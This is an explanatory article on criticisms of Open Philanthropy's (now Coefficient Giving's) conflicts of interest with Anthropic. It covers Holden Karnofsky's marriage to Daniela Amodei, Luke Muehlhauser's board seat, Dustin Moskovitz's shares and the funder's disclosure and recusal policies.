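# Critiques of Open Philanthropy's conflicts of interest with Anthropic

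## How Open Philanthropy and Anthropic are connected

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. It is one of the largest funders of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, was founded in 2021 with safety as its stated priority.

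Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works for the company. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was one of Anthropic's first investors. Writers in the press and on the discussion sites EA Forum and LessWrong have asked whether a funder with these ties can judge Anthropic independently, and whether it told the public enough about them. These questions matter beyond the two organisations because many of the nonprofits that study or criticise AI companies depend on Moskovitz's money.

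### The funder, the foundation and the company

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and other bodies pay them. A staff member called a grant investigator examines a possible grant and argues for or against it. If Open Philanthropy approves the grant, it sends a recommendation to the funder, usually Good Ventures, the private foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The data site Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation* describes Coefficient Giving as the foundation's main philanthropic adviser.

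According to the encyclopedia article *Good Ventures*, Tuna left a job in 2011 to work full time on the Good Ventures foundation. She also joined the board of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In August 2014, a research project inside GiveWell became the Open Philanthropy Project, a joint venture of GiveWell and Good Ventures.

Good Ventures had assets of $7.94 billion and charitable disbursements of about $377 million in the year to June 2024, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. Across all their giving, Moskovitz and Tuna had donated more than $4 billion by late 2025, including over $600 million that year, as Coacci (2025) reported in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*.

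Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures are separate organisations, but the same couple has a leading role in both. Tuna is president of Good Ventures, and Moskovitz is its secretary and treasurer. Both are directors of the foundation, as is Divesh Makan, and none of the three draws a salary from it. Moskovitz also sits on Open Philanthropy's board. Open Philanthropy's profile page *Dustin Moskovitz* describes the couple as its main funders. Moskovitz's private interests are therefore relevant both at Open Philanthropy, whose staff recommend grants, and at Good Ventures, which pays them.

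Anthropic began in January 2021, when seven people left OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, to start a rival. They included Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and his sister Daniela. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects.

Daniela Amodei is both president of Anthropic and chair of its board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to register its shares for public sale in the United States. She is also one of seven members of a founders' company that holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. But a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors, and Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial stake in the company.

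### Conflicts of interest and their remedies

A conflict of interest exists when someone in an official role has a private interest, actual or perceived, that could sway their judgment in that role. The obvious example is money, but the interest can also be a family relationship or a duty to another organisation. The term isn't an accusation, because someone with a conflict may still judge every case fairly. Outsiders, however, may have no way to tell whether they do.

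A grant can create a conflict of interest even if the money goes to a different organization from the one in which the grant investigator has a financial interest. For example, an investigator whose spouse owns shares in an AI company might consider funding a group that rates AI companies on safety. The company wouldn't receive any of the grant, but a harsh rating could hurt it.

Disclosure is the lightest remedy for a conflict of interest, and it leaves the interest in place. An organization can disclose the interest internally, so that the people who approve a grant can discount a colleague's advice, or publicly, so that everyone knows about it, including other donors, applicants and journalists.

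Recusal goes further, because the person with the conflict takes no part in the decision. It works best for a single grant with a clear beginning and end. It is harder to apply to strategy, where a view formed over years can shape hundreds of later choices. It is even harder when the remaining decision-makers report to the recused person.

Divestment or resignation could address some of the conflicts with Anthropic, but not all. Moskovitz could divest by selling shares or giving them away, and an Open Philanthropy employee on Anthropic's board could resign from the board. Karnofsky's tie was his marriage, so while he worked at Open Philanthropy, the available remedies were disclosure and recusal, or a change of job.

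### The ties in order of date

- **January 2021.** Daniela Amodei and six others found Anthropic. She and Karnofsky are already married, and he is running Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had also served on the board of OpenAI, the company the founders had just left.
- **May 2021.** Anthropic raises $124 million in its first large funding round, known as its Series A. Moskovitz is among the investors. He also served for a time as a board observer, someone who attends a company's board meetings without a vote.
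- **2024.** Karnofsky leaves Open Philanthropy and becomes a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington.
- **May 2024.** Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, gives up a seat on Anthropic's board.
- **January 2025.** Karnofsky joins Anthropic as a member of its technical staff.
- **Early 2025.** Moskovitz and Tuna transfer their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit.
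- **November 2025.** Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, leaves for a job at Anthropic. In the same month the funder becomes Coefficient Giving.
- **19 November 2026.** Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange.

Muehlhauser's seat was the most formal of these links, since a director votes on a company's affairs and owes it a legal duty. When Anthropic announced that the software executive Jay Kreps was joining the board, it listed the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital as the three continuing directors. Muehlhauser, a programme head at Open Philanthropy, had therefore held one of four seats, and the husband of Anthropic's president had co-founded Open Philanthropy. Anthropic said Muehlhauser left the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy.

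Karnofsky's move to Anthropic drew less notice at first. The company did not announce it, and the news came out in February 2025, when Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that a company spokesperson had confirmed it. His job was to help shape the company's safety strategy. At the time, investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion.

Moskovitz is on record as a member of Coefficient Giving's board, but it is not established whether Karnofsky is also a member. The current list of directors would settle this. If Karnofsky is a director, his work for Anthropic is a continuing tie between the two organizations, rather than a past tie through a former employee with no remaining role.

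### Whether Open Philanthropy gave Anthropic a grant

Some reference sites list Anthropic among the organisations that Open Philanthropy supports. Longterm Wiki, for example, has a one-line summary of whom Open Philanthropy funds, which names Anthropic alongside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, but gives no amount, date or purpose.

The better evidence points to a private investment. In November 2026 the *New York Times* published an account of Moskovitz's stake, which Matrice Jacobine's LessWrong post *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) quotes at length. Moskovitz told the newspaper that "Cari and I invested in Anthropic", and a spokesman for the couple, Mike Levine, said that they later moved the shares so that they would not personally profit from a sale. That explanation only makes sense if the couple had owned the shares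 themselves, because they would have had no personal profit to give up if a grant had paid for the shares or the foundation had owned them.

An investor receives equity, or shares whose value rises and falls with the company's, whereas a grantmaker receives no ownership stake. If Moskovitz's money was an investment, Open Philanthropy's main funder had a financial interest in Anthropic that a grant would not have created.

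Good Ventures' full tax returns could in principle rule out a grant to Anthropic, because American private foundations must itemise the grants they pay. They must also report their holdings of company stock. ProPublica's summary puts Good Ventures' charitable disbursements at $168.4 million for the year to June 2021, the year of Anthropic's first large funding round, but that single total could include a payment to Anthropic.

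Charities can put money into companies. *Good Ventures* records that the foundation invested in Vicarious, another AI company, in August 2012. A grant to Anthropic was therefore possible, but no known transaction supports the claim that one took place, whereas the private investment is supported by the investor's own statement. An entry for Anthropic in the foundation's itemised returns, or in Open Philanthropy's public database of grants, would change that assessment.

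### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, including a table of how many shares its directors and top executives own. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that Daniela Amodei's total of 241.4 million shares included about 264,500 stock options and restricted stock units held by her spouse, Karnofsky. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the holder has worked for a set time. Companies commonly pay staff with both.

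*Fortune* did not name the spouse, but the description fits Karnofsky, who had by then been at the company for more than a year and a half. At the offering price of $83 a share, 264,500 shares would be worth about $22 million, minus the cost of exercising the options. The true holding may be larger, because the table counts the co-founders' awards only if they vest within 60 days of 30 September 2026. If the same rule applies to a spouse, the table omits any awards that vest later.

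At the offer price, Karnofsky's and Amodei's combined holding is worth about $20 billion, before subtracting the cost of exercising options and any shares that Amodei sold in the offering. Karnofsky's own awards make up roughly a thousandth of that total. All seven co-founders have said that they will give away 80% of their equity.

The ownership table in a prospectus does not list salaries or job descriptions. The place to check the terms on which Anthropic employs Karnofsky is the prospectus's section on dealings with related persons. American securities rules require that section to cover the employment of an executive's spouse if the sums involved exceed $120,000.

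Moskovitz's former stake is harder to trace. The *Times* put its value in the billions of dollars, and Levine declined to name the nonprofit that received it. Securities rules require the ownership table to list outside investors only if they hold more than 5% of a class of voting shares. At Anthropic's listing value, 5% of the whole company would be worth around $75 billion, so a stake of a few billion could easily fall below the threshold. If the nonprofit sold shares in the offering itself, the prospectus would have to name it as a selling stockholder. Unless the final prospectus does so, the public has no confirmed name for the holder.

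The listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KQED. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, their second day of trading. Anthropic was then worth about 25 times as much as when *Fortune* reported Karnofsky's hiring in February 2025. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their shares near the start of that rise. Amodei held equity throughout it, and Karnofsky has been an employee for nearly all of it.

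## Whether the marriage and the board seat were disclosed and handled adequately

Open Philanthropy had a similar conflict nearly four years before Anthropic existed, and that time it told the public. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. As part of the deal, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed on the grant's public page that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as Paul Christiano and her brother, Dario. Both men were then OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.

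Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties on that page but did not say what it had done about them. The page does not name the grant investigator or mention any recusal. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had discussed the grant with its technical advisers, but did not specify whether these included the two who worked for OpenAI. It counted the informal relationships between the two staffs as a point in the grant's favour, because they would make communication easier.

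Recusing Karnofsky would have been awkward because the case for the grant depended on him. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue there for work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

Critics on the EA Forum later pointed out that both Amodeis became vice presidents at OpenAI after the grant, and that those jobs probably helped them raise money for Anthropic. One commenter didn't doubt that Karnofsky sincerely believed in the grant, but thought nobody with such a severe conflict could be trusted to judge so close and important a question. Another replied that they trusted Karnofsky and that influence over OpenAI's leadership was a reasonable aim. Moskovitz has argued on the forum that OpenAI would have started anyway, and would probably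 just have raised its next round sooner. He may be right about the grant's effects, but that doesn't settle whether the right people made the decision.

### The end of published disclosures

Five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. It kept a few because people had already discussed them elsewhere or because readers needed them to understand the basic case for a grant.

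Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives two reasons for the change. Open Philanthropy's views on what information was important to share had evolved, and some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Investigators still had to disclose relationships internally, and grant approvers still had to consider them. Open Philanthropy also decided against turning down every grant with a personal connection, because its investigators know their fields well and would have to pass over some of the best opportunities.

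The critics object that if the OpenAI grant came up again today, Open Philanthropy might publish nothing about the engagement or the shared house. One EA Forum commenter added that the 2017 disclosure may have survived only because people had already discussed it in public.

The privacy argument is strong for a junior investigator who once dated someone at a small charity, but much weaker for the head of the organisation, whose marriage to the president of a major AI company was publicly known. Open Philanthropy could have kept publishing disclosures for its executives while protecting everyone else. It could also have reported how many grants involved a recusal each year, without giving names. The August 2017 change applied regardless of seniority, although Open Philanthropy kept the option of publishing a disclosure where it thought this would help others learn from its work.

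### How the conflict policy works

The internal process that remained has four steps, according to the public summary that Open Philanthropy had on its website in 2025:

1. Each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that could overlap with their grants. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports the investigator financially.
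2. The investigator updates the list at least once a year, and preferably whenever a new conflict arises.
3. The legal team reviews the list, consulting the organisation's leadership and sometimes the investigator, and decides what to do about each conflict. The mildest remedy is to tell the other people who approve the grant. A stronger one is to bring in an independent reviewer, and the strongest is for the investigator to drop out of the investigation.
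4. When an investigation or a renewal begins, the investigator makes sure that their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the remedy.

The remedy depends partly on how serious the conflict is and partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. Availability could matter a good deal in AI safety, a small field where many people qualified to judge a grant know one another. A serious conflict might get a mild remedy because nobody else could review the grant.

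The 2026 version of Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* keeps most of this but softens the third step. In 2025 the legal team listed "material conflicts" that required the investigator to take certain steps, whereas in 2026 it "recommends" measures. The newer text still refers to required steps elsewhere, so the practice may not have changed.

Coefficient Giving also dropped a set of examples, including one of a team member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. That example was the closest in the document to Karnofsky's marriage, though it didn't fit exactly because Anthropic is not known to have received a grant. Both versions cover gains to family members.

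A section added in 2026 discourages staff from serving on nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can conflict with making grants. It recommends acting as a board observer instead. The section is about nonprofits, so it would not literally have covered Muehlhauser's seat at Anthropic, a company, but the reasoning applies equally there.

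### Who could recuse a chief executive

The four steps suit an investigator who has a manager, but they fit Karnofsky poorly because he ran Open Philanthropy when his wife co-founded Anthropic. The legal team settles conflicts in consultation with leadership, which in this case was Karnofsky himself. Neither public summary describes the board ruling on an executive's conflict, though the full internal policy may provide for it.

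The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes a *Sample Conflict of Interest Policy* (2023), though nonprofits are free to use another. It applies to directors, principal officers and members of committees with board powers who have a direct or indirect financial interest in a transaction. According to the Council on Foundations' *Conflicts of Interest and Form 1023*, such a person must disclose the conflict and the relevant facts to the board or a committee, then leave the room while the others discuss the matter and vote on whether a conflict exists. The IRS text allows the person to make a presentation first, but they must leave before the discussion and vote.

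Open Philanthropy's policy is broader than the IRS model in that it covers friends and mentors as well as money, and perceived conflicts as well as actual ones. The IRS model is also built around transactions that might benefit an officer or director, so a grant to a think tank that lobbies on AI law might fall outside it. The model requires disclosure to the board, not the public, so Open Philanthropy's August 2017 change did not fall short of it.

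The IRS model is stricter about who decides. The other board members, rather than an in-house legal team, rule on a chief executive's conflict without the executive present. But even that might not have produced a disinterested decision at Open Philanthropy, because Moskovitz, who sits on its board, was an Anthropic investor himself.

### Karnofsky's answers on the EA Forum

In 2023 Karnofsky was moving from running Open Philanthropy to working on AI safety standards, which he expected companies to enforce themselves at first and governments perhaps to enforce later. He had disclosed on his blog that his wife owned equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An EA Forum commenter asked how he would handle the conflict, and noted that Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing relationship disclosures under his leadership. The commenter wrote that AI companies could design self-regulation mainly to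 look good and avoid government regulation, and that a conflict of interest could bias someone's view of such rules without their realising it.

Karnofsky replied that Amodei had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict if the other person might not know of it, and that he might limit himself to advising without formal powers or decide he couldn't work in the area at all. He also pointed out that many people advising on standards would be employees of AI companies, who have a more direct conflict than he does, and that nobody could sensibly exclude them all.

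The pledge reduces the couple's financial interest but leaves a large one. At Anthropic's offering price in November 2026, the fifth that Amodei has not pledged would be worth about $4 billion. Karnofsky declined on another occasion to disclose how much equity she held, because he thought readers had enough context without it. He was probably right for most purposes, since a reader who knows that an author's wife is president of Anthropic and owns significant equity in it already has good reason to discount what the author writes about the company.

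Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff in April 2024. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) explained that his work no longer involved much grantmaking, and that confusion about this was a significant problem because he had overseen grants in the past. He wanted to get away from the power a funder has over the people around it. He also thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage. But he planned to stay on its board, at least for the time being.

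That last decision undercuts the others. Boards normally oversee the chief executive and the budget, so his influence remained somewhat unclear even though directors don't pick grants day to day. It is not known whether he was still a director when he joined Anthropic.

A commenter on the announcement was concerned that Karnofsky was taking a job at a policy institute when he might be among the people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development. The commenter asked whether he was doing anything about this, such as getting the equity converted into cash. Karnofsky replied that Amodei had no immediate plan to divest fully, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried voting rights that mattered to how Anthropic was governed. He said selling them wouldn't make him impartial anyway, since he would still be married to the company's president. He wrote that the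 conflict "isn't going away" and that readers would have to decide how much weight to give it. He added that he had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the equity.

His point about impartiality is hard to dispute. The point about voting rights was reasonable in 2024 but is somewhat weaker now. When Anthropic listed its shares, it put the founders' 50.1% of the general vote into a single special share that has no economic rights and is held by the founders' company. Amodei could now sell or donate ordinary shares without reducing that block of votes, unless the founders' company ties membership to owning shares.

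### The missing record of recusals

There is no known public record of Karnofsky recusing himself from an AI grant, or of a rule about which grants he had to stay out of. Since August 2017, Open Philanthropy has generally not published the relationships behind its grants, so outsiders could not tell whether he had recused himself.

The period that matters most runs from January 2021, when Anthropic began, to some time in 2023. For those two years or so, Karnofsky led an organisation that made AI safety grants while his wife was building an AI company. By April 2024 he had spent about a year working on AI standards rather than grants, and Alexander Berger had taken over as sole chief executive.

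Open Philanthropy could settle the question by publishing who approved each AI grant in those years and who recused themselves. It would not need to reveal anything new about anyone's private life, because Karnofsky had already written about the marriage.

Karnofsky disclosed the conflict better than Open Philanthropy, the organisation he led. He told readers about it repeatedly and answered hostile questions about it. Open Philanthropy has published a general procedure but has not explained publicly how it applied that procedure to its own chief executive.

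### Muehlhauser's board seat

Muehlhauser's conflict ended when he resigned from Anthropic's board in May 2024. He later gave a fuller explanation than Anthropic's announcement had, saying that the seat had conflicted with his work at Open Philanthropy and with its policy advocacy. As a director he owed Anthropic loyalty and confidentiality, while his grants funded work on how governments should regulate companies like it.

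Some observers thought that leaving the board was the mistake. In *AI #69*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz saw no conflict, and argued that if a director of Anthropic couldn't also advocate strong regulation, something might be very wrong at Anthropic. He also thought the board seat was probably the more important of the two jobs. A commenter agreed, and suggested that Open Philanthropy could easily have found someone with similar views to run its governance programme.

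Mowshowitz's argument has some merit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so a director who favours tougher laws isn't betraying the company as a director of an ordinary firm might be. But the argument leaves out confidentiality. A director learns about unreleased products and lobbying plans, and can't forget them when deciding which policy groups to fund. Leaving the board also meant giving up less than it seemed, because Muehlhauser's seat was due to pass to the Long-Term Benefit Trust that July, about two months later, according to people who had pieced together Anthropic's governance rules.

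Open Philanthropy had already lost influence over an AI company in 2021, when Karnofsky gave up his OpenAI board seat, citing a potential conflict because his wife had helped launch Anthropic. That seat had been central to the $30 million grant, and at least one LessWrong commenter thinks losing it destroyed the value of the deal. Open Philanthropy cannot satisfy both the critics who want it to keep its distance from AI companies and those who want it to have a vote on their boards.

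How Muehlhauser handled the conflict while he held both jobs is less clear than how he ended it. As with Karnofsky, there is no known public list of grants he recused himself from.

### What Anthropic told the public

Karnofsky listed his new job at Anthropic on his LinkedIn profile, but the company did not announce it. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) described the company as having "quietly hired" him. He was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of protocols for managing the risks of powerful models. He reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and not directly to his wife, though she was president of the company.

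The job continued his work at Open Philanthropy and then at Carnegie, where he was designing a framework for spotting dangerous AI capabilities early and committing to protections in advance. Readers of his earlier writing on such frameworks now know that he went on to work on one company's version of them. A short notice from Open Philanthropy would have been useful, particularly if he was still on its board, although he no longer worked there and companies don't usually announce technical hires.

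Later in 2025, an EA Forum writer made a broader complaint about Anthropic's candour. Daniela Amodei had told *Wired* that she was no expert on effective altruism and did not identify with the label, which she thought was "a bit of an outdated term". The writer called it dishonest to suggest that the company had no strong ties to the movement, and listed several, including Karnofsky's career, Dario Amodei's past role as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz's early investment.

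An Anthropic employee replied that the quotations were misleading in isolation, and that almost anyone would look bad if a journalist searched their public statements for the worst ones. But the employee also wished the company were less evasive about its links to effective altruism. Amodei is entitled to reject a label, and she can do so without denying that her husband co-founded Open Philanthropy, so the complaint is weak evidence about how the funder handled its conflict. It does show why outsiders can't rely on Anthropic to point out the conflict.

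### Moskovitz's idea of an appeals board

In a forum discussion about giving effective altruists more say over grants, Moskovitz raised the possibility of an appeals board for claims about conflicts of interest or retaliation. Such a board could have covered executives as well as staff. Open Philanthropy might keep the formal power to decide but would have strong informal reasons to defer to the board. He thought the EA Forum was filling that role in the meantime, and that Open Philanthropy seemed reasonably responsive to it.

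Commenters on the forum did get detailed answers from Karnofsky about equity and divestment. Moskovitz also had a fair point when he wrote that no other foundation has a forum devoted to tearing its grants apart. But commenters can't see the investigators' lists or the legal team's decisions, and they can't make anyone answer. Some also work for groups that need Open Philanthropy's money and may hesitate to accuse it. An appeals board could read the lists in confidence, which would meet the privacy objection from August 2017, and could ask a chief executive which grants he had stayed out of. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 summary of the conflict policy mentions such a board.

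## Whether giving Moskovitz's shares to a nonprofit ended the conflict

Moskovitz gave up his entire personal stake in Anthropic, a more drastic step than anyone else in this dispute took to deal with a financial interest. He and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to the *New York Times* article of 19 November 2026 that Matrice Jacobine reposted.

*Forbes* put the transfer in early 2025, as Wise (2026) notes in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, but the exact day is not public. Some websites date it to November 2025, which is when the news came out. *Forbes* reported it on 7 November, and Coacci mentioned it in *Fortune* three days later without dating it.

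Moskovitz had invested in May 2021, so for nearly four years Open Philanthropy's main funder stood to gain personally if Anthropic did well. The transfer could not change the grants Open Philanthropy made in that time.

The transfer also did not affect Moskovitz's role as a board observer. An observer usually has none of a director's legal duties to the company, but hears much of what directors hear. The dates when he held the role are not public. If he was an observer while Muehlhauser was a director, Open Philanthropy's main funder and one of its programme heads were attending the same Anthropic board meetings.

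### The case that the transfer was enough

American law bars a charity from passing its profits back to its donors, so the gift is final. If Anthropic's shares double in price, Moskovitz and Tuna will be no richer. They gave up a stake then worth roughly $500 million that would now be worth billions. They had already signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to donate most of their wealth, so they would probably have given much of this money to charity anyway. But the pledge isn't enforceable, and the transfer took away their chance to change their minds.

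Moskovitz has also criticised the company in public. He told the *Times* that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." The newspaper published his comments on the day the shares began trading, when most early investors would have praised the company or kept quiet.

Moskovitz's statement is good evidence that he will criticise Anthropic, but weaker evidence that he would accept a loss. A slowdown that applied to every leading company would leave Anthropic's position against its rivals largely unchanged. A claim that he also tried to get the listing delayed is unconfirmed. His statement to the *Times* is about the pace of AI development and doesn't mention the timing of the share sale.

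The critics worry about a different interest, which the transfer left in place. If the nonprofit holding the shares also funds Coefficient Giving's grants, the grant budget still depends on Anthropic's share price. People who have spent years trying to do good with that budget may care about it as much as others care about their own savings. And if the nonprofit is Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna kept a large say over when to sell the shares, because they are two of its three directors.

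### Where the shares are now

Kevin Bass, a Substack writer who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), made this case in September 2026 and called for a Congressional investigation. His post had nearly 5 million views by the next day. He alleged that the Good Ventures foundation holds the shares, that they had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that they make up most of the foundation's portfolio.

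Moskovitz has come close to confirming the first part. Wise quotes his social media post saying, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation". He presumably meant Good Ventures, which Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* calls the couple's foundation. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has written that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient, which is consistent with Good Ventures holding them. But two months after Bass's post, the couple's spokesman still wouldn't name the nonprofit.

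The foundation's latest available tax return doesn't settle the matter. Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion in assets and listed hundreds of public stocks by name, but grouped its private equity and venture capital holdings under generic headings. Anthropic was still a private company, so its absence from the named stocks proves little. The contribution totals don't help much either. According to ProPublica, Good Ventures received $1.9 billion in the year to June 2023 and $801 million in the year after, so an extra $500 million would not stand out.

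Bass's claim about the location is therefore probably right, but it remains an allegation. American private foundations must make public a schedule of their large contributors that describes any non-cash gifts, and this is a better place to check the claim than the list of investments. If the couple gave the shares directly to Good Ventures in early 2025, the gift should appear on the schedule for the year ending June 2025, though possibly under a vague description.

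The $7.7 billion figure is an upper limit, since *Forbes* estimated that the donated holding was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which was valued at $965 billion in May 2026. The stake's value grew with the company's. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in February 2025, and 0.8% of that is $480 million, which is consistent with the $500 million figure.

The claim that the shares make up most of the portfolio looks premature for September. The $7.7 billion stake and the $10.1 billion in assets are figures from different dates, so their ratio of about three-quarters isn't a reliable estimate. The return probably covers the year to June 2025, when the stake was worth about $500 million. If the other $9.6 billion has held its value, a $7.7 billion stake would be about 45% of the total. At the listing price, the stake could be over half. Either way, it would be an unusually large holding in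 one company for a foundation of this size.

### What a fall in the share price would cost

The table multiplies Anthropic's valuation on three dates by the 0.8% ceiling. It isn't adjusted for dilution, which shrinks existing owners' percentages when a company issues new shares, so the figure in the last row is probably somewhat too high.

| Date | Value of Anthropic | Largest likely stake | Cost of a 10% fall |
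|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $60 billion | $480 million | $48 million |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $7.7 billion | $770 million |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $12 billion | $1.2 billion |

On Bass's figure, a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the nonprofit $770 million, about twice the $377 million that Good Ventures paid out for charitable purposes in the year to June 2024. A 10% move would not be unusual for a newly listed technology company. Anthropic's shares rose 7% above the offering price in their first two days of trading.

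The comparison makes the loss look more immediate than it would be, because foundations spend their assets over many years. The law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its investments annually. At that rate, losing $770 million would reduce the required giving by about $39 million a year, or a tenth of what Good Ventures paid out in 2023–24. Coefficient Giving's spending has grown since then. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, including money from other donors. A $770 million loss would equal less than five months of that giving.

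The funder would survive a bad year for Anthropic, but it has a real interest in avoiding one. How much this matters for a grant depends on whether the grant could affect Anthropic's share price. A single critical report would hardly move the share price of a company worth $1.5 trillion, but a law that stopped companies from training larger models might, and Coefficient funds work on AI regulation. The conflict is therefore most serious for grants to groups that want strict laws or a pause, and almost nonexistent for most technical research.

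### What selling the shares would change

If the nonprofit sold its shares and bought a broad mix of investments, the grant budget would no longer depend much on Anthropic. Coefficient's grantees would lose little if the share price fell, and its staff could support a tough law without shrinking their own budget. The nonprofit would pay little or no tax on any gain from the sale.

Selling the shares would have been difficult before November 2026 because Anthropic was not listed on an exchange. The shares now trade publicly, but the nonprofit may still have to wait to sell. Many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027, and early investors often accept similar limits when a company lists. It is not known whether the nonprofit has such a limit.

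If the nonprofit had sold its shares in early 2025 for $500 million, it would have missed out on as much as $7 billion for charity by May 2026. It also has a strategic reason to hold them, which effective altruists call mission hedging. If AI advances faster than expected, the dangers grow and so does the value of AI companies, so a safety funder that owns their shares has more to spend when the need is greatest. This is a serious argument for owning AI shares in general, but a weaker one for holding such a large stake in a single company, which the funder's grantees may have to criticise. Shares in a range of chipmakers and large technology firms would provide some of the same hedge.

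A sale would leave other ties to Anthropic in place. The proceeds would still come from Anthropic's success, and Moskovitz would still be one of the people who helped start the company. A sale also would not affect Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president or Coefficient's relations with a group of possible donors who own far more of Anthropic than Moskovitz ever did.

### Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff

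The seven co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to the Associated Press. That is 16 times the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away in total. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and it matches its employees' gifts of equity with more shares. It has about 5,300 employees, many of whom will become millionaires when they sell.

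Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, or through Coefficient, but Coefficient is well placed to receive it. When it dropped the name Open Philanthropy, it set up separate funds for causes such as global health and AI safety, and it invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join them. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* named Coefficient as one of several groups that could handle large sums from Anthropic staff. The article disclosed that Coefficient is Transformer's primary funder.

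A funder that hopes for such gifts has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic's staff, even if it owns no shares and has received nothing from them yet. This conflict would exist even if Moskovitz had never invested. It could also become larger than the conflict over Moskovitz's shares, because donors who dislike a grant can give elsewhere the next year, while the shares already in the nonprofit can't be taken back.

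In March 2026, an EA Forum writer raised a wider concern, that an AI company's employees could end up paying for the oversight of their own employer, though nobody had planned it. In the writer's account, effective altruism made AI safety a priority, and people who shared that priority went to work for AI companies. Some of the companies became enormously valuable, and their employees became rich. Those employees now plan to give to the causes they believe in, including the organisations that evaluate and oversee their employers.

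The writer compared this to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs. The arrangement is a problem even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, because the institute becomes less able to report that a drug doesn't work. On this view, an overseer is captured once its funding weakens its ability to publish findings that threaten the funder, even if it has no such findings.

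The writer conceded that the argument is weakest in moving from many separate donors to a captured field. Anthropic's employees disagree with one another, and some may fund the company's critics. A drug company is also a single donor, while thousands of employees would give separately. But they share an employer, a social circle, advisers and an interest in the same stock, and the writer argued that this would be enough to steer the money in one direction without coordination. A commenter added that Anthropic's hiring had already selected for similar views.

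The post predicted that over the next five years, if the worry is justified, money from Anthropic equity would make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than the rest. The writer would concede the point if sources outside the industry supplied more than half of the funding and the organisations' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic. The 40% prediction could come true without any organisation softening its conclusions, because it measures dependence rather than bias. The growth of groups that favour binding limits is a better test, though they might also grow slowly because donors find their plans unrealistic.

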